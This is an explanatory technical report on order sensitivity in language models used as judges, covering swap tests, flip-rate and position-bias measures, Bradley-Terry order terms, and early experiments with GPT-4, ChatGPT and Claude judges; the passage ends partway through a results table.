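# Order sensitivity of language models used as judges and graders

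## How language models are used as judges and why order should not matter

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Since about 2023, developers and researchers have also used these models to assess text. The model receives one or more texts, most often answers that other models have written to the same prompt, and returns a preference, score, grade or ranking. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where LLM stands for large language model. In this report, "judge" means a model used in this way, and "response" means a text it assesses.

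A prompt is a single string of text, so a judge that has to consider several things always receives them in some order. Order sensitivity is any change in a verdict caused only by changing that order.

### Why models judge other models

A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, because a short script can compare each answer with the key. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Zheng and colleagues use the example of asking which etiquette norms apply when doing business in Japan, a question with many good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so a good answer in different words can score badly. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), reports that these metrics also miss much of what readers care about, including fluency, logical coherence and creativity.

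People can judge open-ended answers, but this takes time and money. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models to 80 questions. Adding a seventh model would have required more votes from the labellers. Using a language model as the judge makes this kind of comparison cheap enough to run routinely. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the price of evaluating one new model on 500 difficult prompts at about $20. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected some 541,000 judgements from 21 model judges in five weeks.

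*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for the judges' verdicts: ranking models against each other, supplying the reward signal when a developer trains a model, and picking the best of several candidate responses to a question. Outside model development, language-model judges grade students' short answers and flag abusive comments. An error that depends on order can therefore affect a leaderboard, a trained model or a student's mark.

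### The judging formats

The most common format for studying order is pairwise comparison. The judge sees a question and two responses and decides which is better. A minimal prompt might look like this:

> Compare the two responses to the question below. Reply "A" if Response A is better, "B" if Response B is better, or "tie".
>
> **Question:** Why do leaves change colour in autumn?
>
> **Response A:** The green pigment breaks down, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer show through.
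>
> **Response B:** Shorter days make the tree stop producing chlorophyll. Some species also produce a red pigment at this time.

Each position in the prompt where a response can appear is a slot. Whoever builds the prompt has to put one response in the first slot and the other in the second, so every comparison has an order. Some prompts allow a tie, while others require the judge to pick one response, which is called a forced choice. Some ask how strongly the judge prefers one response, for example on a five-point scale. A drawback of comparing every pair of models is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 20 models make 190 pairs for every question. Many benchmarks avoid this by comparing each model only with one fixed baseline model.

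Scoring one response at a time takes even less computation, which grows in proportion to the number of models. In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, the judge receives a question and a single response, writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. However, two responses that differ slightly in quality may get the same rating, and Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. In either format, the prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the question has a correct solution.

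Even when a judge scores a single response, the prompt often contains a list that could be reordered. Many scoring prompts include a rubric that describes, one line per score, what earns a 1, a 2 and so on up to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this is in effect a multiple-choice question with five options in five positions. In the usual layout, each score always has the same position, so a judge that favoured the last position would simply look generous. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) separates score from position by listing the score descriptions from lowest to highest, from highest to lowest, or in random order.

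A rubric prompt may also ask for several scores at once, such as scores for the coherence, relevance and fluency of a summary. The criteria then appear in some order, even when the prompt gives only a range for each score, with no described score options to rearrange.

A judge can also receive three or more responses together and either name the best one or rank them all. Developers use this format to pick one of several responses, and search engines use it to sort documents by relevance. A pair has only two possible orders, but four responses have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so trying every order of a long list is impractical.

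Batch grading also puts many items into one prompt, but the items are unrelated. They might be 25 comments to check for insults, or 25 students' answers to mark, and the judge returns a separate verdict for each. Batching saves money because the prompt includes the instructions once instead of 25 times. It assumes that the verdict on an item stays the same whatever the other items are, whatever order they come in and whichever slot the item occupies. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls this property "separability". Nothing in the usual design of a language model guarantees it. The model generates its verdicts in sequence, so the twelfth can be influenced by all 25 items and the eleven earlier verdicts. Order can therefore affect a verdict through both the item's own slot and the sequence of its neighbours.

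### The requirement that order should not matter

Take the two responses about autumn leaves. Nobody wrote either of them with the other in view, and the person who built the prompt could just as well have put them the other way round. Which one is better depends on the question and the two texts, and these are the same in both arrangements. Let *J*(*q*; *x*, *y*) be the response that the judge prefers for question *q* when response *x* stands in the first slot and *y* in the second, or "tie" if it prefers neither. The requirement is then

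*J*(*q*; *x*, *y*) = *J*(*q*; *y*, *x*)

for every question and every pair of independent responses. Because the labels belong to the slots, the letter in the verdict has to change for the preference to stay the same. A stable judge, in the words of *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, should "reverse A and B decisions after the swap" and keep its ties.

Few people would dispute that the order of the responses should not affect the verdict, and the standard pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues includes the instruction "Avoid any position biases". To check whether a judge meets this requirement, researchers use a swap test, in which the judge assesses the same pair twice, once in each order. If it prefers a different response each time, the result is called a flip.

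If a judge's verdict flips, so that it prefers *x* in one order and *y* in the other, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. When one option is better, the verdict for the other is an error. When they are equally good, both verdicts are errors because the judge should have declared a tie. Under forced choice, where ties are not allowed, an equally good pair has no right answer, so a flip is arbitrary rather than mistaken, but the verdict still carries no information about quality.

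Researchers can run the swap test on any pair of responses, on any subject, without knowing which response is better or paying for human labels. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to test programs whose correct output they do not know. They run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that keeps the sentiment should leave the label unchanged. If the label changes, at least one label is wrong, even though no one has checked either.

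The swap test can expose a judge's errors but cannot confirm that its verdicts are correct. If a verdict flips, the test does not show which of the two was wrong. Consistent verdicts are weak evidence of quality, since a judge that always chose the longer response would pass every swap test in which the lengths differed.

The requirement applies to independent responses, not to texts whose sequence carries meaning, such as the turns of a conversation. Adding a strong response to a ranking can properly lower another's position, but presenting the same responses in a different order should not change the ranking. The requirement also covers the order in which a rubric lists its scores. Although the numbers 1 to 5 have a natural order, each score has its own description, and the description that best fits a response does so wherever it appears in the list.

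A similar symmetry can hold for a whole benchmark. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) describes it for AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a baseline's. If a model wins 30% of comparisons against the baseline, the baseline must win 70% against the model, and any model must score 50% against itself. This is much weaker than requiring that order not change any single verdict. If the benchmark assigns slots at random, even a judge that always picks the first slot meets it on average, because each side is first equally often.

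### Reliability, validity and position bias

The judge that always picks the first slot always repeats its verdict on exactly the same prompt, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. But it has no validity, meaning that its verdicts don't measure what they should. Its preferred response changes whenever a pair's order is swapped, and if the pairs come in random order, it chooses the better response half the time, which is no better than chance. Norman and colleagues use this case to argue that evidence of repeatability alone cannot justify trust in a judge.

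Some judges give different verdicts on repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. Such a judge will flip on some pairs by chance when the order is swapped, so the number of flips should be compared with how often its verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated before all of them are attributed to order.

Order sensitivity is also broader than position bias, which is a systematic preference for a particular slot. A preference for the first slot is called primacy, and a preference for the last slot is called recency. Suppose two judges each assess 100 pairs in both orders, and each picks a different winner in 20 pairs when the order is swapped. In all 20, the first judge chooses the first slot both times, which shows primacy. The second judge chooses the first slot both times in ten of its 20 pairs and the second slot both times in the other ten. Its position bias would average out to zero,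 even though it is inconsistent on as many pairs as the first judge. In batch grading, the difference between order sensitivity and position bias can be even larger, because reordering the surrounding items can change the verdict on an item that stays in the same position.

### The datasets

Six public datasets recur in research on judges, and they differ in what makes one response count as better.

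MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. It comes with human preference votes on pairs of model answers. People often disagree when the two answers are close in quality.

JudgeBench and LLMBar are meant to remove that element of taste. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from 350 pairs of responses on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The same model wrote both, so style offers few clues about which is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which has 419 pairs. In each, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking more polished. In 319 of the pairs, that polish is deliberately meant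 to mislead the judge.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It was designed for reward models, which give each response a separate numerical score during training, so the order of the two responses was not an issue. Researchers who show both responses to a judge side by side have to choose an order. Because the dataset always lists the preferred response first, Norman and colleagues randomised the order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new human-written prompts.

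AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto are benchmarks for ranking models, not for testing judges. In both, a judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline, and the ranking is based on the judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts, which Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

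## How order sensitivity is measured

A swap test gives two verdicts for each pair of responses, one for each order. Most measures of order sensitivity count the combinations of these verdicts, but studies count them differently, and some use the same name for different quantities.

### Flip rate and net position bias

Suppose a judge compares *N* pairs in both orders and must pick a winner each time. Each pair then ends in one of three ways. The judge picks the same response twice (*C* pairs), the first slot twice (*B*₁ pairs) or the second slot twice (*B*₂ pairs). Dividing by the number of pairs gives three rates:

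- flip rate = (*B*₁ + *B*₂) / *N*
- primacy rate = *B*₁ / *N*
- recency rate = *B*₂ / *N*

Some papers call the flip rate the conflict rate. Others report position consistency, which is one minus the flip rate.

Net position bias measures how far a judge leans towards one slot overall. Norman and colleagues define it as |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of all verdicts, across both orders, that go to the first slot. A pair on which the judge keeps its preference adds one win to each slot, so it cancels out. Under forced choice this leaves

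net position bias = |*B*₁ − *B*₂| / 2*N*.

The table compares two judges that each assess 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts each.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same response both times | 60 pairs | 60 pairs |
| First slot both times | 20 pairs | 40 pairs |
| Second slot both times | 20 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Verdicts for the first slot | 100 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
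| Net position bias | 0 | 0.20 |

Since *B*₁ + *B*₂ is never smaller than |*B*₁ − *B*₂|, the flip rate is at least twice the net bias. It is exactly twice the net bias when every flip goes the same way, as with Judge 2. The net bias doesn't set a maximum for the flip rate, so a judge with zero net bias could flip on any share of its pairs.

Both the net bias and the flip rate are needed, because the net bias matters most for totals under a fixed order and the flip rate matters most for anyone who relies on single verdicts. If a benchmark always put the same model in the first slot, Judge 2 would pick that model in all 40 unstable pairs. Judge 1 would pick it in 20 and its opponent in the other 20, so the win rate would look fair even though 40 verdicts still depended on the order.

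Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use a signed measure called preference fairness. Its raw score is

(recency rate × recency's share of flips) − (primacy rate × primacy's share of flips).

Recency's share of flips is *B*₂ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂), and primacy's is *B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂). Substituting these reduces the expression to (*B*₂ − *B*₁) / *N*, the recency rate minus the primacy rate. The final scale runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second. Judge 1 scores 0 and Judge 2 scores −0.40. Under forced choice, preference fairness is therefore twice the net bias, with a sign to show the direction.

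Shi and colleagues designed preference fairness because some earlier studies looked only at the pairs that flipped. Under that approach, a judge that flipped on two pairs out of 100, both times towards the first slot, would have a primacy share of 100%. Its preference fairness would be −0.02, which better reflects how little the slot affects its verdicts.

They also extend both measures to lists. The judge sees *p* candidates in *p* different orders, arranged so that each candidate occupies each slot once, and counts as consistent only if it picks the same winner every time. For preference fairness, they treat a choice of the first slot as primacy and a choice of any other slot as recency, so a judge that favoured the middle of a list would register as favouring recency.

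### A model with a slot bonus

A simple model shows which pairs will flip. Let *d* be how much better the judge finds the response in the first slot than the one in the second, and let *b* be a fixed bonus for being in the first slot. A negative *b* means that the judge favours the second slot. The judge picks the first slot when

*d* + *b* > 0.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of *d* but leaves *b* unchanged, so in the other order the judge picks the first slot when −*d* + *b* > 0. The judge therefore picks the first slot in both orders if *b* > |*d*|, and the second slot in both if −*b* > |*d*|. Setting aside exact equality, a pair flips exactly when |*d*| < |*b*|, meaning that the difference in quality the judge sees is smaller than the effect of position.

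The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. A judge with a bonus of 0.5 will flip on 25% of pairs if the quality differences in a dataset are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and on 50% if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Shi and colleagues also found that judges are more consistent when the quality gap is larger. Comparing flip rates from different datasets can thus be misleading.

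With a fixed bonus, all the flips also favor the same slot. This is true of Judge 2 but not Judge 1, whose flips are split between the slots. Judge 1's pattern requires either a bonus that varies from pair to pair or verdicts that are partly random.

Adding randomness turns the rule into a probability. In the usual version, the judge picks the first slot with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*d* + *b*)).

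With a bonus of 0.4, the first slot wins about 60% of comparisons between equally good responses. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strengths from paired comparisons, with a term for order. The original model gives each competitor a strength *s* and sets the log-odds that *i* beats *j* to *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order effect, which Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies to the advantage of playing white in chess. Written for judges, the model is

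log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *ab*,

where *a* is +1 if *i* is in the first slot and −1 if it is in the second. The order effect multiplies the odds, so it becomes an addition on the logarithmic scale. An advantage of this form, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), is that the size of the order effect does not depend on the competitors' strengths. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit a separate *b* for each judge.

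In this version, randomness causes flips even without a slot bonus. When two responses are equally good, a judge with *b* = 0 flips half the time, and raising *b* to 0.4 increases that only to 52%. The direction of the flips changes far more, with the primacy rate rising from 25% to 36% and the recency rate falling from 25% to 16%. A high flip rate alone is therefore poor evidence of a slot preference on close pairs.

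*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley-Terry model with an order term, rather than average win rates, for evaluations of this kind. The usual order term is constant across pairs, which may be unrealistic. Glickman lets the advantage of playing white vary with the players' average strength, although his preliminary evidence for this in chess was inconclusive. For judges, a constant *b*, like net bias, misses order effects that cancel out across pairs. For Judge 1, the fitted *b* would be near zero, and the model would treat all 40 flips as noise.

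Some judges give probabilities instead of a single choice. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that *i* wins when *i* is in the first slot, and *p*ⱼᵢ the probability that *j* wins when *j* is in the first slot. If order has no effect, the two add up to 1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes position bias as a departure from 1. A total of 1.2, for example, means the first slot receives an average probability of 60%.

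### How ties change the count

A judge that is allowed to declare ties can change its verdict without reversing its preference, for example by preferring response *x* in one order and calling the pair equal in the other. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, keep these cases separate, while Shi and colleagues classify them as primacy or recency.

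| Verdicts in the two orders | Zarei and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same response twice | Consistent winner | Consistent |
| Tie twice | Stable abstention | Consistent |
| First slot twice | Strict reversal | Primacy |
| Second slot twice | Strict reversal | Recency |
| Tie once, first slot once | Tie/preference disagreement | Primacy |
| Tie once, second slot once | Tie/preference disagreement | Recency |

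Let *B* be the number of strict reversals, *U* the number of tie/preference disagreements, *T* the number of stable ties and *C* the number of consistent winners. Zarei and colleagues then define

- strict reversal rate = *B* / *N*
- total order disagreement = (*B* + *U*) / *N*
- winner coverage = *C* / *N*
- tie-adjusted bias = *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 50 pairs, switches to the other answer for 10, declares a tie in only one order for 25, and declares a tie both times for 15. Its flip rate is 10% if only switches between answers count and 35% if any change counts. Among the 60 pairs where it picked a winner both times, it switched on 17%. All three figures are correct, but readers could form very different opinions of the judge depending on which one they see.

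Allowing ties can reduce strict reversals while increasing total disagreement. In one setting tested by Zarei and colleagues, a tie option cut strict reversals from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8% but raised total disagreement to 39.2%. Winner coverage also matters, because a judge that declared every pair a tie would have no disagreement but would be useless for ranking.

Ties also complicate net bias. Norman and colleagues report a net bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189 for the model Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. These figures would be impossible under forced choice, where a net bias of 0.192 requires a flip rate of at least 0.384. Their judges could declare ties, however, and the definition |P(first wins) − 0.5| doesn't specify how to count them. If ties stay in the total, a judge with no slot preference that calls 38.4% of comparisons a tie will choose the first slot in only 30.8% of comparisons,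 which gives a net bias of 0.192.

The Bradley-Terry model can include ties as a third outcome. In the version that *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver, the order effect increases the weight of a win for the first item and leaves the weight of a tie unchanged. Glickman explains that in models of this family, the odds of a win against a loss do not depend on how common ties are. If judges fit such a model, researchers could drop the ties and estimate the slot bonus from the remaining verdicts. Judges may not fit it, however, because when Zarei and colleagues offered DeepSeek-V3.1 a tie option, its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though it used the option in only one of 1,200 pairs. A slot bonus estimated under forced choice may therefore not apply to a prompt that allows ties.

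### Separating order from randomness

Zarei and colleagues give a formula for how chance changes of verdict affect the flip rate. If each verdict independently reverses with probability *p*, a flip rate of *F* becomes

*F*[(1 − *p*)² + *p*²] + (1 − *F*)[2*p*(1 − *p*)].

Randomness moves every flip rate towards 50%. With *p* at 10%, a judge that was otherwise insensitive to order would flip on 18% of pairs, and one with a true flip rate of 40% would appear to flip on 44%.

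Repeating the prompt in the same order controls for random variation between calls, because a judge unaffected by order gives different verdicts as often across opposite orders as across identical calls. If the judge prefers response *x* with probability *q*₁ in one order and *q*₂ in the other, the disagreement rate across opposite orders exceeds the rate across identical calls by the average of (*q*₁ − *q*₂)² over all pairs of responses.

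Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompt three times for a sample of their comparisons. Under forced choice, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on identical prompts 1.6% of the time and flipped on 45% to 47% of pairs when the order was swapped, so randomness explains almost none of its flips. GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict on identical prompts 14.9% of the time and flipped on 21% to 26% of pairs, so more than half of its flip rate could come from randomness.

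The simplest measure of test-retest reliability is the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. Shi and colleagues use a variant called repetition stability, which is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict on each question, averaged over the questions. They ran each prompt three times. With three runs and two options, a judge that flipped a coin would score 0.75 on average, so a score of 0.85 is only 0.10 above chance. Norman and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. They also turned off response caching, since stored answers would make any judge look perfectly repeatable.

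This control is still needed when the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, is zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdict differed from its majority verdict in 7.9% of trials at temperature zero, compared with 13.9% at the default setting. Yagubyan calls this the "flip rate", but it measures disagreement among repeated trials, not the result of a swap test.

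### Separating the slot from the quality of the response

The same study illustrates a second problem. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. Response A in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and response B from GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini chose A in most trials on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first slot.

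The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The paper describes a random order for each trial, but it defines A in one place as the response shown first and in another as GPT-4o-mini's answer. If A always came first, the result could reflect the slot, the quality of the answers or a preference for the judge's own writing, a possibility that Yagubyan acknowledges. If the order was random and A refers to GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 72% doesn't measure the effect of the slot. The two sets of answers received similar average scores, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes a large quality difference less likely but doesn't isolate the slot's effect.

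Yagubyan also reports significant position bias for both judges on 24 of the 29 questions, based on a test of whether A and B won equally often. But this test would also count a judge as biased if it correctly picked the better answer in all 50 trials. The paper doesn't give separate results for each order, which would have shown whether the judges were favoring a position or an answer.

A study that never changes the order of its pairs usually cannot separate a slot bonus from a difference in quality, but a pattern across several models can reveal the bonus. Suppose a judge sees model *x* before *y*, *y* before *z*, and *z* before *x*, and the model shown first wins 60% of the time in each comparison. In the Bradley-Terry model, strengths alone could not produce this result, because the three differences in strength add up to zero around the loop, so the slot bonus is the only remaining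 explanation.

Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this. The comparisons must connect all the models and include at least one loop in which the order effects do not cancel. A single pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop. A benchmark that compares every model with one baseline in the same slot each time has no loop. If the baseline always comes first, a bonus for the first slot looks exactly like a stronger baseline, however many responses the judge compares.

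Even a proper swap test usually keeps the label "A" on whichever response comes first, so it can't distinguish a preference for that label from a preference for the first position. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the labels independently of the order.

### Agreement with human labels

Cohen's kappa measures how well a judge's verdicts agree with human labels after allowing for chance:

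κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases where the judge and the humans agree, and *p*ₑ is the share where they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If both choose the first slot half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. A judge that always picks the first slot gets a kappa of zero.

The order of the responses can make kappa meaningless. In RewardBench's original order, the correct label is always "A". A judge that chooses A 95% of the time agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so kappa is zero. The same happens at any other percentage below 100. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was zero for every judge under the fixed order. After they randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

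Kappa also needs to be calculated on the same comparisons as any figure reported beside it. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human label 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.489. Chance agreement of about one third, which they give as the reason for the gap, would produce a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably arises because their match rate leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa, as they describe it, treats ties as a third label.

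### How the verdict is read

Researchers also have to decide how to get a verdict from the model. They can let the judge write its answer and then search the text for the verdict. Another method takes less computation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and score every possible next token before choosing one. Researchers can therefore compare the scores of the two permitted labels, such as "X" and "Y", for the first token of the answer. This method always returns a verdict, even when the judge would have begun with something else, such as an explanation.

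*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether the two methods give the same flip rate. The judges were five small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and three sizes of Qwen3. They compared pairs from LLMBar and a 620-pair set from JudgeBench, seeing each pair in both orders. The prompt asked for exactly one character. For the written verdicts, the judges could produce up to 500 tokens, with a second attempt with a limit of 1,500 if no verdict appeared.

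Many judges did not follow the instruction to answer with one character. With the labels X and Y, Qwen3-8B would have begun its answer with a label in both orders on only 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 100% of LLMBar pairs. Changing the labels to 1 and 2 raised the JudgeBench figure to 67.6%. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a label.

The two methods gave very different flip rates when a judge was not ready to answer. Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 such cases from five combinations of Qwen3 model and label set on JudgeBench. The judge flipped in 829 of them (89.7%) under the first-token method and in 439 (47.5%) when it wrote out its answer. The difference was 42.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 46.7). In 827 of the 829 first-token flips, the first slot won both times.

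How a judge's answer is read can greatly change the flip rate on a whole benchmark. For Qwen3-8B with the labels X and Y, the first-token flip rate on JudgeBench was 73.1%. It fell to 51.1% when Villuri and colleagues used written answers for the pairs on which the judge did not begin with a label.

Accuracy changed much less, by under one point in seven of the ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. On the undecided pairs, the judges were close to chance with either method. A judge that chooses the first slot in both orders is right once and wrong once, which also gives 50% accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss the problem, even though it would greatly inflate a measurement of order sensitivity.

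Villuri and colleagues describe first-token flip rates as upper bounds on the flip rates of written answers. The bound held in every condition they tested, but the evidence for a large gap between the two comes only from Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other two model families produced just 19 undecided pairs between them, too few to analyse. The result may also depend on requiring a one-character answer, and Villuri and colleagues expect a larger gap with prompts that invite reasoning.

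A judge that begins its answer with a label sometimes reaches a different final verdict. In samples of 300 such pairs per judge, this happened in 5.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers with a readable verdict, 5.4% of Phi-3.5-mini's, and none of Llama-3.1-8B's.

The first-token method matters in practice because AlpacaEval 2.0 calculates its main win rate from the probabilities of a single output token. Villuri and colleagues found no published position-bias figure based on this method, so their result is a reason for caution in future measurements, not a correction to past ones. They recommend that studies report which method they used, which labels the prompt offered and how often the judge's answer began with one of them. In their tests, generating a written answer only when the first token is not a label would have avoided 85.5% of the generation, but would have missed cases in which the judge later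 changes its choice.

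## Controlled experiments that swap two answers

The first controlled swap tests of model judges date from 2023. In those tests, swapping the order of two answers often changed a strong judge's verdict when the answers were close in quality, but seldom when one was clearly worse. Later experiments tested how far that pattern holds and what else affects how often verdicts change.

Many of the judges in this research, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first Claude models, are several generations old. Norman and colleagues measured net position biases between 0.002 and 0.192 in 21 newer judges, so the early flip rates should not be applied to current models.

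### Vicuna against ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge answers to 80 questions from an early chatbot benchmark. Each comparison was between Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and either ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, then explained the scores. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. The prompt told the judge not to let the order of the responses affect its judgement.

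| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Pairs with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

The last column includes changes to or from a tie, so it is not a pure flip rate.

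When ChatGPT was the judge, the winner depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 questions when Vicuna's answer came second, but on only two when it came first. Someone promoting either model could therefore have chosen the order that favored it.

GPT-4 favoured the first slot and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat Alpaca on 30 questions from the first slot and 72 from the second. The gain of 42 equals the number of changed verdicts, so every change must have favoured the second slot. GPT-4's changes were more mixed. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna's wins against ChatGPT fell from 41 to 19 when it moved to the second slot, a net loss of 22, but 37 verdicts changed. The other 15 changes either cancelled out or were between a tie and a loss.

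When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions when Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT and on 5.0% when Vicuna was compared with Alpaca. Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality gap between Vicuna and Alpaca was usually too large for answer order to change the verdict. The slot-bonus model predicts this pattern. As a judge, ChatGPT still changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs of Vicuna and Alpaca answers, so the same gap did not make its verdicts as stable as GPT-4's.

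Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the difference between GPT-4's two scores. Verdicts often changed when the scores were within one point of each other, and were relatively stable when they were at least three points apart. This suggests that an answer's position seldom affected GPT-4's scoring by as much as three points. But because GPT-4 assigned the scores itself, they don't establish how far apart the answers really were.

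The verdict format requested in the prompt also affected how often verdicts changed. With the same questions and Vicuna–ChatGPT answer pairs, swapping the answers changed 82.5% of ChatGPT's verdicts when it had to score both answers, but 50.0% when it had to name the better one or call them the same.

Three of the researchers labelled the 80 Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs, seeing the answers in random order. With the scoring prompt and a random order, GPT-4 matched their majority verdict on 52.7% of the pairs (kappa 0.24) and ChatGPT on 44.4% (kappa 0.06), so ChatGPT's agreement with the majority was barely better than chance. The individual researchers averaged 71.7%, but this figure is inflated because each one's vote counted towards the majority. The experiment was small, with one set of 80 questions and three annotators from the same team, but the order effects were far too large to be explained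 by sampling error. Wang and colleagues then tested corrections, such as averaging the scores from both orders.

### Two answers from the same model

Zheng and colleagues made the quality gap as small as they could by sampling both answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One answer in a pair might still be better, but neither the first nor the second was systematically better, and even people could not always tell them apart. The judges could declare a tie.

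| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unreadable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the prompts to measure random variation, but chance alone would split the inconsistent pairs about evenly between the two slots. GPT-4's split was 24 to 4, and the other two judges' splits were even more lopsided.

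The judges always returned a tie when given two identical answers, but when the answers differed even slightly, they chose one, often the first.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the first slot, but Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured the second, even though both teams used a version of the same model. Their answers and prompts were different. The format alone does not explain the contradiction, because GPT-3.5 also favoured the first slot (33.8% to 11.2%) when Zheng and colleagues asked it for two scores. A model's name is evidently not enough to predict which slot it will favour.

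Zheng and colleagues also renamed "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" to separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its label. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed. It was consistent on 66.2% of pairs and still favoured the first answer on 28.7%, so the name does not explain its preference.

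Warning the judges against position bias had little effect. When a shorter prompt omitted both the warning and the request for an explanation, consistency fell by 1.3 percentage points for Claude-v1, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 7.4 for GPT-3.5. In a set of 80 pairs, one pair accounts for 1.25 points.

An appendix repeats the test with GPT-4 judging GPT-3.5's answers against those of other models:

| GPT-3.5's opponent | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
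|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
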